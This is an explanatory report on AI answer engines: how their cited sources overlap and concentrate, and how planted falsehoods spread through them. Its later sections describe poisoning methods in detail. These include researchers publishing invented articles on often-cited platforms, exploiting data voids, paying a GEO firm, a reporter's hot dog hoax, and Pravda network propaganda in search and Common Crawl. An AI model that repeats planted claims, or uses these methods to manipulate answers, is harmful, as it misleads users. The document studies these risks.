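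To see whether such errors had spread to people, Spiro examined 179 questions that were open both before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The forecasters' collective estimates moved towards the models', but both could have been moving towards the truth as news came in. After Spiro allowed for that, a gap of ten percentage points between the models and the forecasters was associated with a shift of only about 0.2 points towards the models, too little to distinguish from zero (p = 0.36).

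The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so it is weak evidence that the models had no influence. Spiro estimates that a reliable test would need about 500 questions. The timing also made an effect unlikely, because the second estimate for each question was the first one recorded after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT was two months old and the models in the study had not yet come out.

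Spiro then compared human and model biases across five subjects, such as technology and health. Their correlation was 0.87 before ChatGPT's release and −0.28 afterwards. Spiro suggests that the models learned existing human biases from their training data. That is plausible, but five subjects are very few, and neither correlation was statistically significant.

Metaculus forecasters also don't represent the general public well. Their collective forecasts were much more accurate than those of any of the three models, so they had little reason to defer to AI. But many users of answer engines are looking up something they know little about. In BBC research published alongside the news study, just over a third of UK adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately, as did almost half of those under 35.

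## Do answer engines draw on the same web sources?

When answer engines read the same inaccurate page, differences between their models offer little protection against repeating its errors. Researchers usually cannot see which pages an engine reads, so they compare the pages that different engines cite.

### Measuring overlap and concentration

Jaccard similarity measures the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of items they share by the number of different items across both. When Liu and colleagues ranked the sites that ten answer engines cited, the top tens of Google's AI search and Grok shared eight of twelve different sites, a similarity of 0.67. Two lists can have a low score and still agree a fair amount. For example, two top-20 lists with a similarity of 0.20 share about seven sites.

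The Gini index shows how unevenly one engine spreads its citations. If an engine cites *n* sites, and site *i* gets *xᵢ* citations, the index is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄),

where x̄ is the average number of citations per site. Suppose an engine makes ten citations to five sites. If each site gets two, the index is 0. If one site gets six and the others get one each, it is 0.4. It approaches 1 when a few sites out of very many get nearly all the citations.

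Engines with high Gini indexes can still share few sources, because each may cite a different set of sites most often. A fault at one of those sites would then mostly affect one engine's users. A low index can also hide reliance on very few sites, since an engine that cited only two sites, equally often, would score 0.

### Mostly different pages

*Scoring With the Engine* found the lowest overlap. It put 15 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity in June 2026. When two engines answered the same question, their cited pages had an average similarity of 0.008, and 85% of these pairs of answers had no cited page in common. ChatGPT and Google never cited the same page. But all 15 questions were about software for tracking AI search, and the author, Benjamin Tannenbaum, founded a company that sells such software. The figures therefore only suggest what larger academic audits might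 find.

Liu and colleagues put 120 questions, about half in Chinese and half in English, to ten engines in March 2026. They collected 17,211 citations of 6,356 sites. The average similarity between two engines was 0.201 for their top 20 sites and 0.161 for their top 50. More than half of the pairs combine an engine for the English-language web with one for the Chinese-language web, and those pairs had less in common on average. Two engines that a British traveller might use therefore probably overlap more than the average pair.

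*Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used 11,000 real Google queries on eleven topics to compare ordinary Google results with three AI systems: Google's AI Overviews, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with web search, and Perplexity's search combined with a Grok model. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) ran 500 queries on both search engines in June and July 2026, in English and in Chinese translation.

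| Lists compared | Study | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Pages cited for one question, four engines | *Scoring With the Engine* | 0.008 |
| Sites cited for one question, four engines | *Scoring With the Engine* | 0.027 |
| All cited sites, Baidu and Google in Chinese | Li and colleagues | 0.032 |
| Top 20 sites, ten engines | Liu and colleagues | 0.20 |
| Top 100 sites, GPT-4o-mini and AI Overviews | Huang and colleagues | 0.24 |
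| Top 100 sites, Perplexity and AI Overviews | Huang and colleagues | 0.35 |
| Top 100 sites, AI Overviews and ordinary Google results | Huang and colleagues | 0.68 |

Much of the variation in measured overlap comes from what each study counted. Two engines can both cite Reddit often without ever citing the same thread, so lists of most-cited sites overlap more than lists of pages. Full lists of sites overlap less than lists of the top 100 because they include thousands of sites that an engine cited only once. Overlap in pages matters most when a single page is wrong, while overlap in sites matters more when a site goes offline or starts blocking crawlers.

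Random variation explains only part of the difference between engines. ChatGPT often cites different pages when asked the same question twice. But *Scoring With the Engine* found that ChatGPT's citations were much more similar to its own from the day before (a similarity of 0.17) than to those of any other engine (no more than 0.006).

These findings complicate the claim that answer engines form a monoculture. If engines cite mostly different pages, a page with an error will usually reach only some users of one engine.

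### How concentrated is each engine?

*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six answer engines with Google and Bing search results on 55,936 queries, many of them based on search trends from July and August 2025. All six answer engines spread their citations across sites more evenly than either search engine did, as measured by the Gini index, but the difference was clear only for Gemini and Grok, and for ChatGPT against Google. Of all the sites in the study, 37% appeared only in the answer engines' citations.

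However, each user saw fewer sites per question. An answer cited 3.4 sites on average, while a first page of ordinary results listed 7.3. Grok cited no sites in 82% of its answers, and Gemini cited none in 38%. The public as a whole may still get information from a wider range of sites than before.

Some engines concentrate their citations on a few sites much more than others do. In Liu and colleagues' data, the 20 most-cited sites received 20.5% of the citations from the Chinese engine DeepSeek, but 70.8% of those from Baidu's Wenxin. Baijiahao, a publishing platform that Baidu also owns, received a fifth of Wenxin's citations. ChatGPT cited Wikipedia most, at 3.2% of its citations.

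Li and colleagues found a similar contrast between Baidu's AI overviews and Google's:

| Overviews | Gini index | Share of the most-cited site |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu, in Chinese | 0.895 | 27.1% |
| Google, in Chinese | 0.500 | 6.6% |
| Google, in English | 0.462 | 5.5% |

The three sites Baidu's engine cites most all belong to Baidu. The study counted them separately, so citations are even more concentrated by owner than by site. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in Doubao, an engine from ByteDance. Sites that ByteDance owns or is closely tied to received 26% of Doubao's citations, over thirteen times their share of other engines' citations. When one company supplies the engine, the index and many of the sources, a mistake in its moderation rules could affect all three.

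### What citations leave out

Engines that share an index can still cite different pages. Copilot's search is part of Bing, but Zhang and colleagues found that it cited only 8% of the sites on Bing's first page, compared with 18% of those on Google's. ChatGPT cited 4% of Bing's and 12% of Google's. ChatGPT's closer match with Google doesn't show that it uses Google's results, since Copilot also matched Google more closely.

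Google's AI Overviews and its ordinary search results also draw on different sources. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and found that the AI Overviews cited only 44% of the top five ordinary results. The overviews cited more commercial health publishers and fewer academic and government sites than appeared in those results.

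Two engines can therefore share a failure even when their citations rarely overlap. If the aviation regulator's page dropped out of an index that both use, both would lose the best source on flight compensation. Each might then cite a different travel blog, and an audit of their citations would show no overlap.

Citations also don't fully show where an answer came from. Agnoli and colleagues used a classifier to compare the overviews' statements with the pages they cited. After correcting for the classifier's mistakes, they estimated that the cited pages supported 57% of the statements that had citations. Of all statements, 21% were factual claims with no citation. They also had a language model grade the overviews against checklists written by physicians, and found no relation between an overview's accuracy and how well its citations supported it. Some of the content probably came from the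 model's training, and engines that cite different pages could still have learned the same misconception in training.

### Different pages, same claim

Counting pages treats every copy of a report as a separate source. Suppose a claims company publishes a wrong summary of the flight compensation rule and six travel blogs copy it. If ChatGPT cites three of the blogs and Gemini cites the other three, the Jaccard similarity of their citations is zero, but both answers contain the same mistake. Comparing all six blogs would not reveal the mistake, because they all repeat it.

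Many news organisations republish reports from agencies such as Reuters and AP. Zhang and colleagues found that ChatGPT cited these two agencies more prominently than Google or Bing listed them, while the ordinary search results gave more prominence to broadcasters and newspapers such as CNN and USA Today. ChatGPT could therefore cite Reuters while Google lists a newspaper's copy of the same story, and a reporter's error would reach both sets of users. *Scoring With the Engine* acknowledges that comparing exact web addresses misses syndicated and translated copies. None of these audits traced pages back to a common original, so nobody knows how much more overlap that would reveal.

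Wikipedia comes closest to being a common source for the engines. It was the most-cited site in every system that Huang and colleagues audited. GPT-4o-mini cited it for 49% of queries and Perplexity for 58%. AI Overviews cited it for 28%, but only 58% of queries produced an overview, so about half of the overviews cited Wikipedia. The answers also used more of the content of Wikipedia pages than of other cited pages. These figures are probably higher than they would be for everyday searches, because Google compiled the queries to test question answering from Wikipedia.

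A site's share of answers is a better guide to how many users its mistakes could reach than its share of citations. In Liu and colleagues' data, Wikipedia received only 3.2% of ChatGPT's citations, but ChatGPT gave an average of 12.6 citations per question, or about 0.4 citations of Wikipedia. If no answer cited Wikipedia more than once, about 40% of answers cited it.

Li and colleagues also compared the text of answers. Baidu and Google cited almost entirely different sites, but their answers to the same questions were fairly similar. Median similarity scores in the three comparisons ranged from 0.70 to 0.81, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The score reflects subject matter as well as agreement, so two answers that use nearly the same words could score highly even if one says that an airline owes compensation and the other says that it doesn't. The result shows that different sources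 need not lead to very different answers, but not that the answers made the same claims.

#### Familiar brands and obscure subjects

Answer engines may recommend the same brands because their models learned about those brands in training. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked four AI systems for 1,000 product rankings, such as the best smartphones or airlines. The average similarity between the sites each system cited and Google's top ten results ranged from 4% for GPT-4o to 15% for Perplexity.

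The researchers then tested how much the cited text affected GPT-4o's rankings. They gave the model excerpts from web pages, swapped the names of two products or businesses wherever they appeared, and asked for a new ranking.

| Average change in rank, in places | Well-known products | Little-known businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Excerpts in a different order | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| Two names swapped | 2.6 | 4.6 |

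Swapping the names changed the rankings only slightly more than shuffling the excerpts did. These averages cover whole lists, so they don't show whether the two swapped names traded places. But the rankings of well-known products were much steadier, which suggests that they depended more on what the model had learned in training. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT often added brands that none of its cited pages mentioned, which also suggests reliance on training. Neither study measured how often different companies' engines recommend the same brands. Because the companies' models share many errors, their recommendations may well overlap far more than their citations do.

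Engines might also cite more of the same pages when few pages cover a topic. Chen and colleagues compared 108 questions about famous brands, such as Nike and Adidas, with 108 about more specialised ones, such as the coffee makers AeroPress and Chemex. For most systems, overlap with Google was three to four percentage points higher for the specialised brands, but overlap between the AI systems was only 1.1 points higher.

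That is a small effect, but many websites review AeroPress. The effect could be much larger in a data void, a topic with little reliable material, because every engine has to choose from the same few pages. A planted page also has the least competition there.

### Will there be enough independent pages?

A variety of citations protects users only if publishers keep producing independent pages. *AI and the Collapse of the www* (Chan, 2026) describes how answer engines could reduce that supply. Publishers use some of the money they earn from visits, such as advertising revenue, to produce new pages. An engine that answers the question itself diverts some of those visits. If it diverts too many, the remaining income no longer pays for enough new pages to replace those that go out of date, a state Chan calls "subcritical".

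Suppose, for illustration, that income from visits normally pays for 110 new pages for every 100 that go out of date. If answers divert a fifth of the visits, and income falls in proportion, publishers can afford only 88. After ten rounds of replacement at that rate, the stock of pages would shrink to 28% of its original size.

In Chan's model, this can happen even if the content is truthful, the answers are accurate and the users are rational. It can also reinforce itself, because visits give search engines information about which sources are good. Fewer visits make ordinary search worse, so more people turn to AI.

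#### The best publishers leave first

Peyronnet (2026), in *When Search Eats the Web*, models a similar process in more detail. Let *e* be the share of a page's value that an answer engine keeps instead of sending visitors to the site. A publisher of quality θ, between 0 and 1, earns r(1 − e)θ if it lets the engine's crawler in. If it blocks the crawler, it earns

ωθ − κ

from subscriptions, licences and direct visitors, where κ is the fixed cost of blocking. Publishers choose whichever pays more.

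With r = 1, ω = 0.6 and κ = 0.1, no publisher blocks the crawler until the engine keeps half the value of each page. When the engine keeps 60%, every publisher with a quality above 0.5 blocks it, and at 70%, every publisher above 0.33 does. The highest-quality publishers block first because subscription income rises with quality, while the cost of blocking is the same for everyone.

The publishers who stay earn less and so produce less. Peyronnet also assumes they switch to material that goes out of date quickly, such as live data, because engines extract the most value from durable pages. Above a certain value of *e*, new material no longer makes up for what becomes outdated, and the stock of pages open to crawlers shrinks towards zero. Below that value, the web gets smaller and worse but can recover if engines send more visitors back.

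Peyronnet's results suggest that more engines may not bring more variety. When several engines compete, each gets the full benefit of the value it keeps but bears only part of the harm from a shrinking web. Under a technical condition, adding competitors therefore never lowers *e*, and with many engines *e* approaches the threshold. A single engine optimized for the long run stays below the threshold, but one optimized only for today's answers may not. Several competing engines could thus end up drawing on a poorer set of pages than a single engine optimized for the long run.

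Both models leave out benefits that might offset the damage. Krasowski's *Generative AI, Information Supply and Quality Online* (2026) includes one: AI diverts readers from websites but also makes content cheaper to produce. The number of pages could therefore stay steady or grow while the number of independent pages falls.

#### From models to measurements

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) estimates that AI Overviews reduce visits from search engines to the English Wikipedia by about 100 million a month. Peyronnet cites the same research as finding that daily traffic to the affected articles fell by about 15%. Wikipedia doesn't sell advertising, so it doesn't lose income in the way Chan describes, but a smaller audience could make writing for it less rewarding.

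There is much less evidence on whether publishers produce less after losing visits to AI answers. None of these studies measures this, and nobody has found a real-world threshold beyond which the web would shrink. The models show that a collapse is possible under certain assumptions, but not how close it is or whether those assumptions hold.

### Sites that block AI crawlers

Many publishers have started to withhold their content from AI systems, as Peyronnet's model predicts. Peyronnet cites measurements showing that about 25% of the thousand most popular sites restrict AI crawlers, compared with about 10% of the top million. These figures compare sites by popularity, not quality, but McKay and Spina (2026), in *AI is eating website traffic, websites are blocking AI*, report that sites with misinformation are far less likely to block AI crawlers.

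An engine that respects these restrictions may therefore have worse pages to choose from, even if nobody has tampered with those pages. If a newspaper's consumer desk blocks crawlers and the claims companies do not, the answer a traveller gets will depend more on firms that profit from claims. Research that Peyronnet cites suggests that restrictions did not noticeably reduce the engines' general knowledge, but did weaken their answers in specialised fields when major publishers withdrew.

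Blocking is imperfect because a site's robots.txt file is only a request that crawlers stay away, and some companies may ignore it. Another study Peyronnet cites found that large publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost traffic compared with those that did not, which supports the model's assumption that blocking hurts publishers. Publishers also have reasons to block that the model leaves out, such as the cost of serving pages to crawlers that bring no readers.

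A hosting company could make many sites unavailable to answer engines at once. McKay and Spina wrote in August 2026 that Cloudflare would start blocking AI crawlers by default on 15 September on pages with advertising. They reported that Cloudflare serves at least 30% of the 10,000 most popular sites, and they expected up to 30% of top sites to disappear from AI Overviews. That is an upper limit, since the default covers only pages with advertising and site owners can change it. But such a default could cause engines with different models and indexes to lose access to the same pages on the same day.

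### Pages that AI wrote

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, checked how many of the pages cited by answer engines were written by AI. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, collected 26,266 different pages that the engines cited, and retrieved the text of 19,154. Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text, classified about 16% of these pages as AI-written.

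The true share of cited pages that are AI-written is probably higher. Pangram correctly identified all 200 human texts in one test, but in another it missed 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as AI-written. If it missed the same proportion of AI-written pages among those cited, the share would be about 23%. AI-written pages can be accurate, and the audit did not check whether these were.

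| Engine | Gini index | AI-written share of cited pages | AI-written pages per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.65 | 7% | 1.1 |
| Gemini | 0.60 | 15% | 1.1 |
| Perplexity | 0.56 | 9% | 0.7 |
| Copilot | 0.49 | 28% | 2.3 |

The last column is the number of AI-written pages each engine cites, divided by the 712 questions. The result is the same for ChatGPT and Gemini because ChatGPT cites about twice as many pages as Gemini.

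Concentrating citations on fewer sites may have helped the engines avoid AI-written pages. The 25 most-cited sites received 24% of all citations but accounted for only 3% of the AI-written pages. Nearly all the rest came from sites the engines rarely cited. ChatGPT, which had the highest Gini index, had the lowest share of AI-written pages, and Copilot had the lowest index and the highest share. Gemini and Perplexity don't fit this pattern, and four engines are too few to establish a rule. Still, an engine that cites many little-known sites does not necessarily have a healthy variety of sources.

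AI-written pages also weaken the protection that comes from citing different pages. Two websites with different owners may have generated their articles with the same model, and models from different companies often make the same mistakes. An engine that cites both sites may therefore be relying on sources that are not independent. If the engine's own model makes the same mistake as the pages, they will seem to confirm it.

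A person can also write an article whose content comes from AI. *RAG Collapse* (2026) describes a writer who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films, then writes the article without further help. An answer engine could later cite that article as independent support for the model's list. Detectors like Pangram would not flag the article, because a human wrote the text. The 16% in Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit does not include such articles. Writers who relied on the top Google results created similar repetition before AI, but AI has made it much easier to produce these articles in large numbers.

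## Can one planted falsehood reach several answer engines?

Answer engines mostly cite different pages, but people who want to spread a falsehood can publish it on several sites, including ones that different engines often cite.

An answer engine may find a page containing a planted falsehood in a live search and repeat the claim within hours. A company may also collect the page as training data, and its next model may repeat the claim months later without searching. The company can block the site to keep the page out of its search results, but removing a claim from a model that has already learned it is much harder.

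Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means publishing or editing web content so that answer engines cite it. Businesses use it to promote real products, but it can also get false claims cited.

### An invented concept

In April 2026, Liu and colleagues at Fudan University in China tested the search route on the same ten engines whose citations they had counted in March. They invented an engineering concept and confirmed that none of the engines had information about it. Then they used ordinary accounts to publish an article about it on each of nine public websites, and asked the engines about it every day. The articles contained made-up names and figures, so any answer that included one of them must have drawn on the articles.

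Eight of the ten engines cited the articles within seven days. The percentages below cover only the answers each engine gave from the day it first cited one of the articles.

| Engine | Answers citing the articles | Answers repeating an invented detail |
|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao | 100% | 0% |
| Grok | 94% | 53% |
| Doubao | 86% | 66% |
| Kimi | 65% | 50% |
| Wenxin | 64% | 48% |
| Google AI | 45% | 6% |
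| Perplexity | 37% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 35% | 10% |
| Qwen and DeepSeek | never | never |

Six of these engines mainly serve users in China. The four that a British traveller might use all cited the articles, but only Grok often repeated the invented details. Google and ChatGPT did so in two answers each, and Perplexity never did. Yuanbao's figures come from only five answers. The researchers did not measure whether the answers endorsed the details or expressed doubt about them.

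Planted articles had much less effect when they competed with other pages. The team also published articles about an invented keyboard, and articles that added made-up evidence to a real debate about whether AI will replace junior programmers. Only three engines cited the articles on each of these topics. Once they had, invented details appeared in about 5% of their answers about the keyboard and 4% of those about programmers, compared with 32% for the engineering concept. The keyboard and the concept were both invented, but an engine asked to recommend a keyboard can find many pages about real ones.

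The researchers then repeated the test with ten more made-up subjects, including a snack shop, a theme park and a television show, and published only three articles about each. Nine of the ten reached at least one engine. On average, 4.5 engines repeated invented details about each subject, with a range of zero to eight. The exception was a storage box, whose name the engines apparently mistook for something else.

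### Where the articles appeared

The choice of website mattered a lot. Liu and colleagues wrote five pairs of articles about little-known travel destinations and published one of each pair on a site the engines often cited and the other on a site they rarely or never cited. In all five cases, the engines picked up the article on the often-cited site first. One rarely cited site needed 20 articles before any engine used it, and 40 articles on a website the researchers ran got no citations within a week.

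Some of the sites that engines often cite are fairly easy to publish on. Of 22 publishing platforms that the researchers tried, 15 had low or medium barriers to both opening an account and posting. Because the engines cite the same sites repeatedly, outsiders have a way to influence the answers without access to the search index.

Deleting the articles did not immediately remove them from answers. The researchers took everything down after 11 days and kept asking questions for four more days. Citations fell, but Doubao was still citing the deleted articles about the engineering concept when the test ended, and several other engines cited them occasionally. The engines had probably stored copies.

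To see whether GEO firms could do the same, the team paid one $14 to promote an invented imaging technique on the Chinese web. Within 28 minutes of the payment, the firm had published 13 posts on five sites. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated some of the invented details. The team made only one purchase, at a price that covered a single engine, so the test provides little evidence about how often such services work or whether they can reach several engines at once.

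Liu and colleagues do not claim that their method can reliably control arbitrary answers, rankings or recommendations. They mostly chose topics with little competing material, partly to avoid misleading anybody. Influencing answers about a popular product or a political dispute might take more articles, or accounts with a longer history.

The researchers also asked about their inventions by name, which hardly anyone else would have done. A planted falsehood can mislead many people only if it concerns a topic that they will ask about but that few reliable sources have covered.

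### The hot dog contest

Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, planted a falsehood in two answer engines with a single web page in February 2026. He posted an article on his personal website ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, based on an invented contest in South Dakota. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact, as Germain explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory—by hacking AI*.

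This seems to conflict with the 40 articles on the Fudan team's own website, which got no citations. Germain's site may already have had some standing with search engines. There were also no other pages about the contest, whereas the Fudan articles were about real places. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's data showed no search interest in the topic, which made it easy to dominate.

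Germain also invented a list of traffic police officers who were good at hula-hooping. The interviewer searched for it while recording the programme, and Google's AI Overview described two of the invented officers as real people.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a competing account of a hot dog contest, but the engine still named Germain as champion. By then a BBC article and several blog posts had mentioned Germain's claimed victory. The BBC article said the claim was false, but Germain suspects the article still helped it rank higher. If so, a correction can sometimes make a falsehood easier for an engine to find.

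Companies have a financial reason to try similar things. Germain cites a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind. About 44% of the time, it cited a company's own list that ranked the company first. Such a list may be biased without being false, but Germain also found AI answers that repeated a fake study's claims about a medical product.

In May 2026, Google said its rules against search spam also cover AI answers, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026). Google called this a clarification of rules it already enforced, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*.

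### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Fudan and BBC tests used harmless made-up claims. Whether political propaganda gets into answers in the same way is more disputed, and most of the dispute concerns the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The network published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024 but has few human readers; one of its English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month.

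NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers, debunked them in 48% and gave no real answer in the rest. NewsGuard tracks misinformation and sells AI companies a product for dealing with it, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

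Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They asked four chatbots 13 questions, posing each question four times from Manchester, England, and four times from Bern, Switzerland. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published in March 2025 | Tested on 22 April 2025 |
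| Chatbots | Ten | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok |
| Questions | Neutral, leading and hostile | Neutral, with a yes-or-no answer |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated a false claim | 33% | 5% |
| Linked to the Pravda network | 12% | 8% |

#### Different questions

The wording of the questions may explain much of the gap. One false claim was that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. The app had never been available in Ukraine. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of the ten chatbots accepted the premise. Alyukov and colleagues instead asked whether Zelensky had banned it.

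NewsGuard asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, as if the claim were true, and as someone trying to produce misinformation would. If the neutral questions had led to false answers 5% of the time, as in the later study, the other two styles would have had to average about 48% for the overall rate to reach 33%. That is plausible for questions that assume a falsehood or ask the chatbot to write one.

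But wording can't explain everything. NewsGuard also asked, neutrally, whether fighters from Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, and four of the ten chatbots answered yes. Alyukov and colleagues included the same question in their test.

The two groups also chose different chatbots and scored the answers differently. NewsGuard counted an answer as false even if it repeated a claim with a warning, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. Companies had at least six weeks to respond to NewsGuard's report before the later test.

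NewsGuard's own results improved over this period. In its *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), chatbots failed to counter the network's claims 24% of the time, compared with 52% in March. Both figures include non-answers, which the 33% figure for March leaves out. The improvement could partly reflect a different choice of claims.

The studies' results are much closer on how often chatbots linked to the Pravda network. NewsGuard found links to the network's false stories in 56 answers, but chatbots repeated false claims in 151, so at least 95 of the false answers had no such link. Two of the ten chatbots never cite sources, which accounts for some of these, and others may have taken the claim from another website or from the question. The 33% figure is therefore a better measure of how easily chatbots repeated certain false claims than of how much the Pravda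 network influenced them.

#### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to data voids, not to manipulation. They divided their questions into three groups:

| Questions | Example | Answers linking to the network |
|---|---|---|
| Three on widely covered claims | Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine? | 0 of 96 |
| Five adapted from NewsGuard | Did Zelensky ban Truth Social? | 14 of 160 |
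| Five on obscure claims | Does the Pentagon supervise 13 bioweapons laboratories in Armenia? | 20 of 160 |

The researchers argue that if the network had successfully "groomed" the models, its sites should have appeared in answers to all three groups. Nearly all the links came from Copilot. Only four of the 34 answers with links used them to support a false claim, although about a third of the other 30 presented the network's sites as one side of a disagreement between sources.

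The results cover only 13 questions in English on a single day, so the 5% figure, like NewsGuard's 33%, is not a general error rate. Data voids may not explain every false answer, since four chatbots repeated the effigy story even though NewsGuard describes it as widely debunked.

A data void doesn't rule out deliberate planting. A network that publishes millions of articles doesn't need to look for data voids, since some of its articles will end up in them. Propagandists can also create a data void by inventing a name.

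*AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes a false story that chatbots from Meta and You.com both repeated. In January 2025, Russian state media reported that a Danish F-16 pilot called Jepp Hansen had died in a Russian strike on Ukraine. Denmark's military said it had no such instructor. Until then, the name had been linked only to an obscure 19th-century immigrant to the US, so a search for it now found mostly the false story. By contrast, journalists had covered the massacre of civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha extensively in many languages, and when NewsGuard, where Sadeghi works, asked about it, every chatbot except DeepSeek correctly blamed Russia.

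Likewise, a false page about flight compensation has to compete with pages from the regulator, airlines and consumer groups. If the page describes a compensation scheme with an invented name, there are no other pages about that scheme to compete with it.

A topic can also be a data void in one language but not in another. Sadeghi describes tests in which chatbots were especially likely to cite the Pravda network in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. Someone who asks several engines a question in Finnish may therefore get the same falsehood from each, even though the same question in English could get the correct answer.

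There is good evidence that some propagandists want to influence AI. John Mark Dougan, an American who produces propaganda in Moscow, told a meeting there in January 2025 that "we can actually change worldwide AI". The Cipher Brief quotes leaked documents that describe a plan to shape what AI systems will later "know" about the war in Ukraine. But Alyukov and colleagues point out that propagandists also have reasons to exaggerate their success.

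Blocking the network's websites only partly solves the problem. In NewsGuard's May 2025 audit, some chatbots had stopped citing those sites but still repeated Russian falsehoods, linking to other unreliable sites instead.

### A sanctioned source in five models

A larger test from July 2026 also found that models sometimes accept propaganda as evidence. Nilsson-Julien reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that the think tank Demos tested models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral in English, French and German on 50 claims made by the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation presents itself as a human rights group. Yevgeny Prigozhin, who led the Russian paramilitary Wagner Group, founded it in 2021, and both the EU and the US have sanctioned it.

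| Response to the claims | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Endorsed them or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate | 16.6% |
| Discussed the topic without mentioning that the source was under sanctions | 30.9% |
| Rejected or debunked them | 52% |

All five models cited the group favourably at least once. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini cited one of the group's articles as evidence for the claim that Ukraine was using dead soldiers in meat products.

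OpenAI objected that it had since retired this model and had offered it only to developers, not in ChatGPT. Mistral also distinguished the model Demos tested from its finished product. Google's model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was the one Alyukov and colleagues had tested more than a year earlier. The results are therefore a poor guide to what users of current answer engines would see.

Miller, who led the research, reports in *AI Manipulation* (2026) a total of 3,000 answers, with links to 437 different pages that carried the group's content. Many of these pages were on other websites, which made one source look like many. An engine that requires several sources for a claim could still accept it by counting these pages as independent.

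Miller also argues that the group set up its websites to attract AI systems, since 98% of the pages examined let AI crawlers take unlimited text. This is weak evidence of intent, because most websites allow AI crawlers. A blog post, flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, makes a similar objection and adds that the researchers asked leading questions. As with NewsGuard's audit, neutral questions might have produced fewer false answers.

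### Falsehoods in training data

Many AI developers train models on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so a falsehood in the archive could reach several models. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026, found that the archive contained 37 articles from the main English-language site of the Pravda propaganda network in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

That is still a tiny share of the archive, which adds roughly two billion items with each monthly release. But it could be a much larger share of the archive's material on a subject that few other sites cover, so data voids matter in training as well as in search.

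DFRLab could not test whether models had learned from the network's articles. Detecting memorised text requires a base model, one not yet trained to act as a chatbot, and companies have released few large ones. The researchers used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose training data ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles.

The researchers could test older propaganda. In January 2023, the Russian state broadcaster RT published an article with false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl archived it at least 17 times that year. When the researchers gave Llama the beginning of the article, the model produced the rest almost word for word. But they could not get it to reproduce anything from another Russian propaganda site, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. Meta filters its training data, so a page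 in the archive does not necessarily reach the model.

A model can also continue a memorised article yet answer that its claims are false when someone asks about them. DFRLab did not test how the model answers such questions, and it used only one company's model, so the audit does not show that several chatbots learned the same falsehood from Common Crawl.

DFRLab also cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a large model. The World Economic Forum describes the result more narrowly, as embedding a hidden vulnerability. Embedding a vulnerability is different from convincing a model of a false fact that many other documents contradict.

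DFRLab says that the only remedy for harmful training data is to retrain the model, which is very expensive. An answer engine can partly work around the problem by looking up a reliable page and using that instead of what its model learned. This doesn't always work, as with the assistants that still named Francis as Pope, and a data void may contain no reliable page.

### Several engines at once

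The clearest cases of one falsehood in several engines all came through live search or from chatbots that could search.

| Falsehood | Other material on the topic | Engines or chatbots that repeated it | How long observers followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented engineering concept | None | 6 of 10 (8 cited it) | 15 days |
| Ten other inventions | None | Between 0 and 8 of 10 | 7 days |
| Hot dog contest | None at first | Google and ChatGPT | Until after a rival's attempt failed |
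| Death of a Danish pilot | Very little | At least 2 | Not reported |
| Ban on Truth Social | Little | 6 of 10 | One audit |
| Burning of a Trump effigy | Some, including debunks | 4 of 10 | One audit |

Most of these topics had little or no competing material. The longest daily record of any single falsehood is the Fudan team's, which covers 15 days, so nobody knows how many would have lasted for months. NewsGuard's repeated audits suggest that broader Russian narratives can last for months, even when the pages behind them change.

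In the Fudan test with ten inventions, a second engine offered limited protection. If one engine repeated an invented detail at some point during the week, there was a 50% chance that another engine, chosen at random, had too. That is about as bad as the earlier example, where ten engines got half their errors from a shared index, even though real engines cite mostly different sites.

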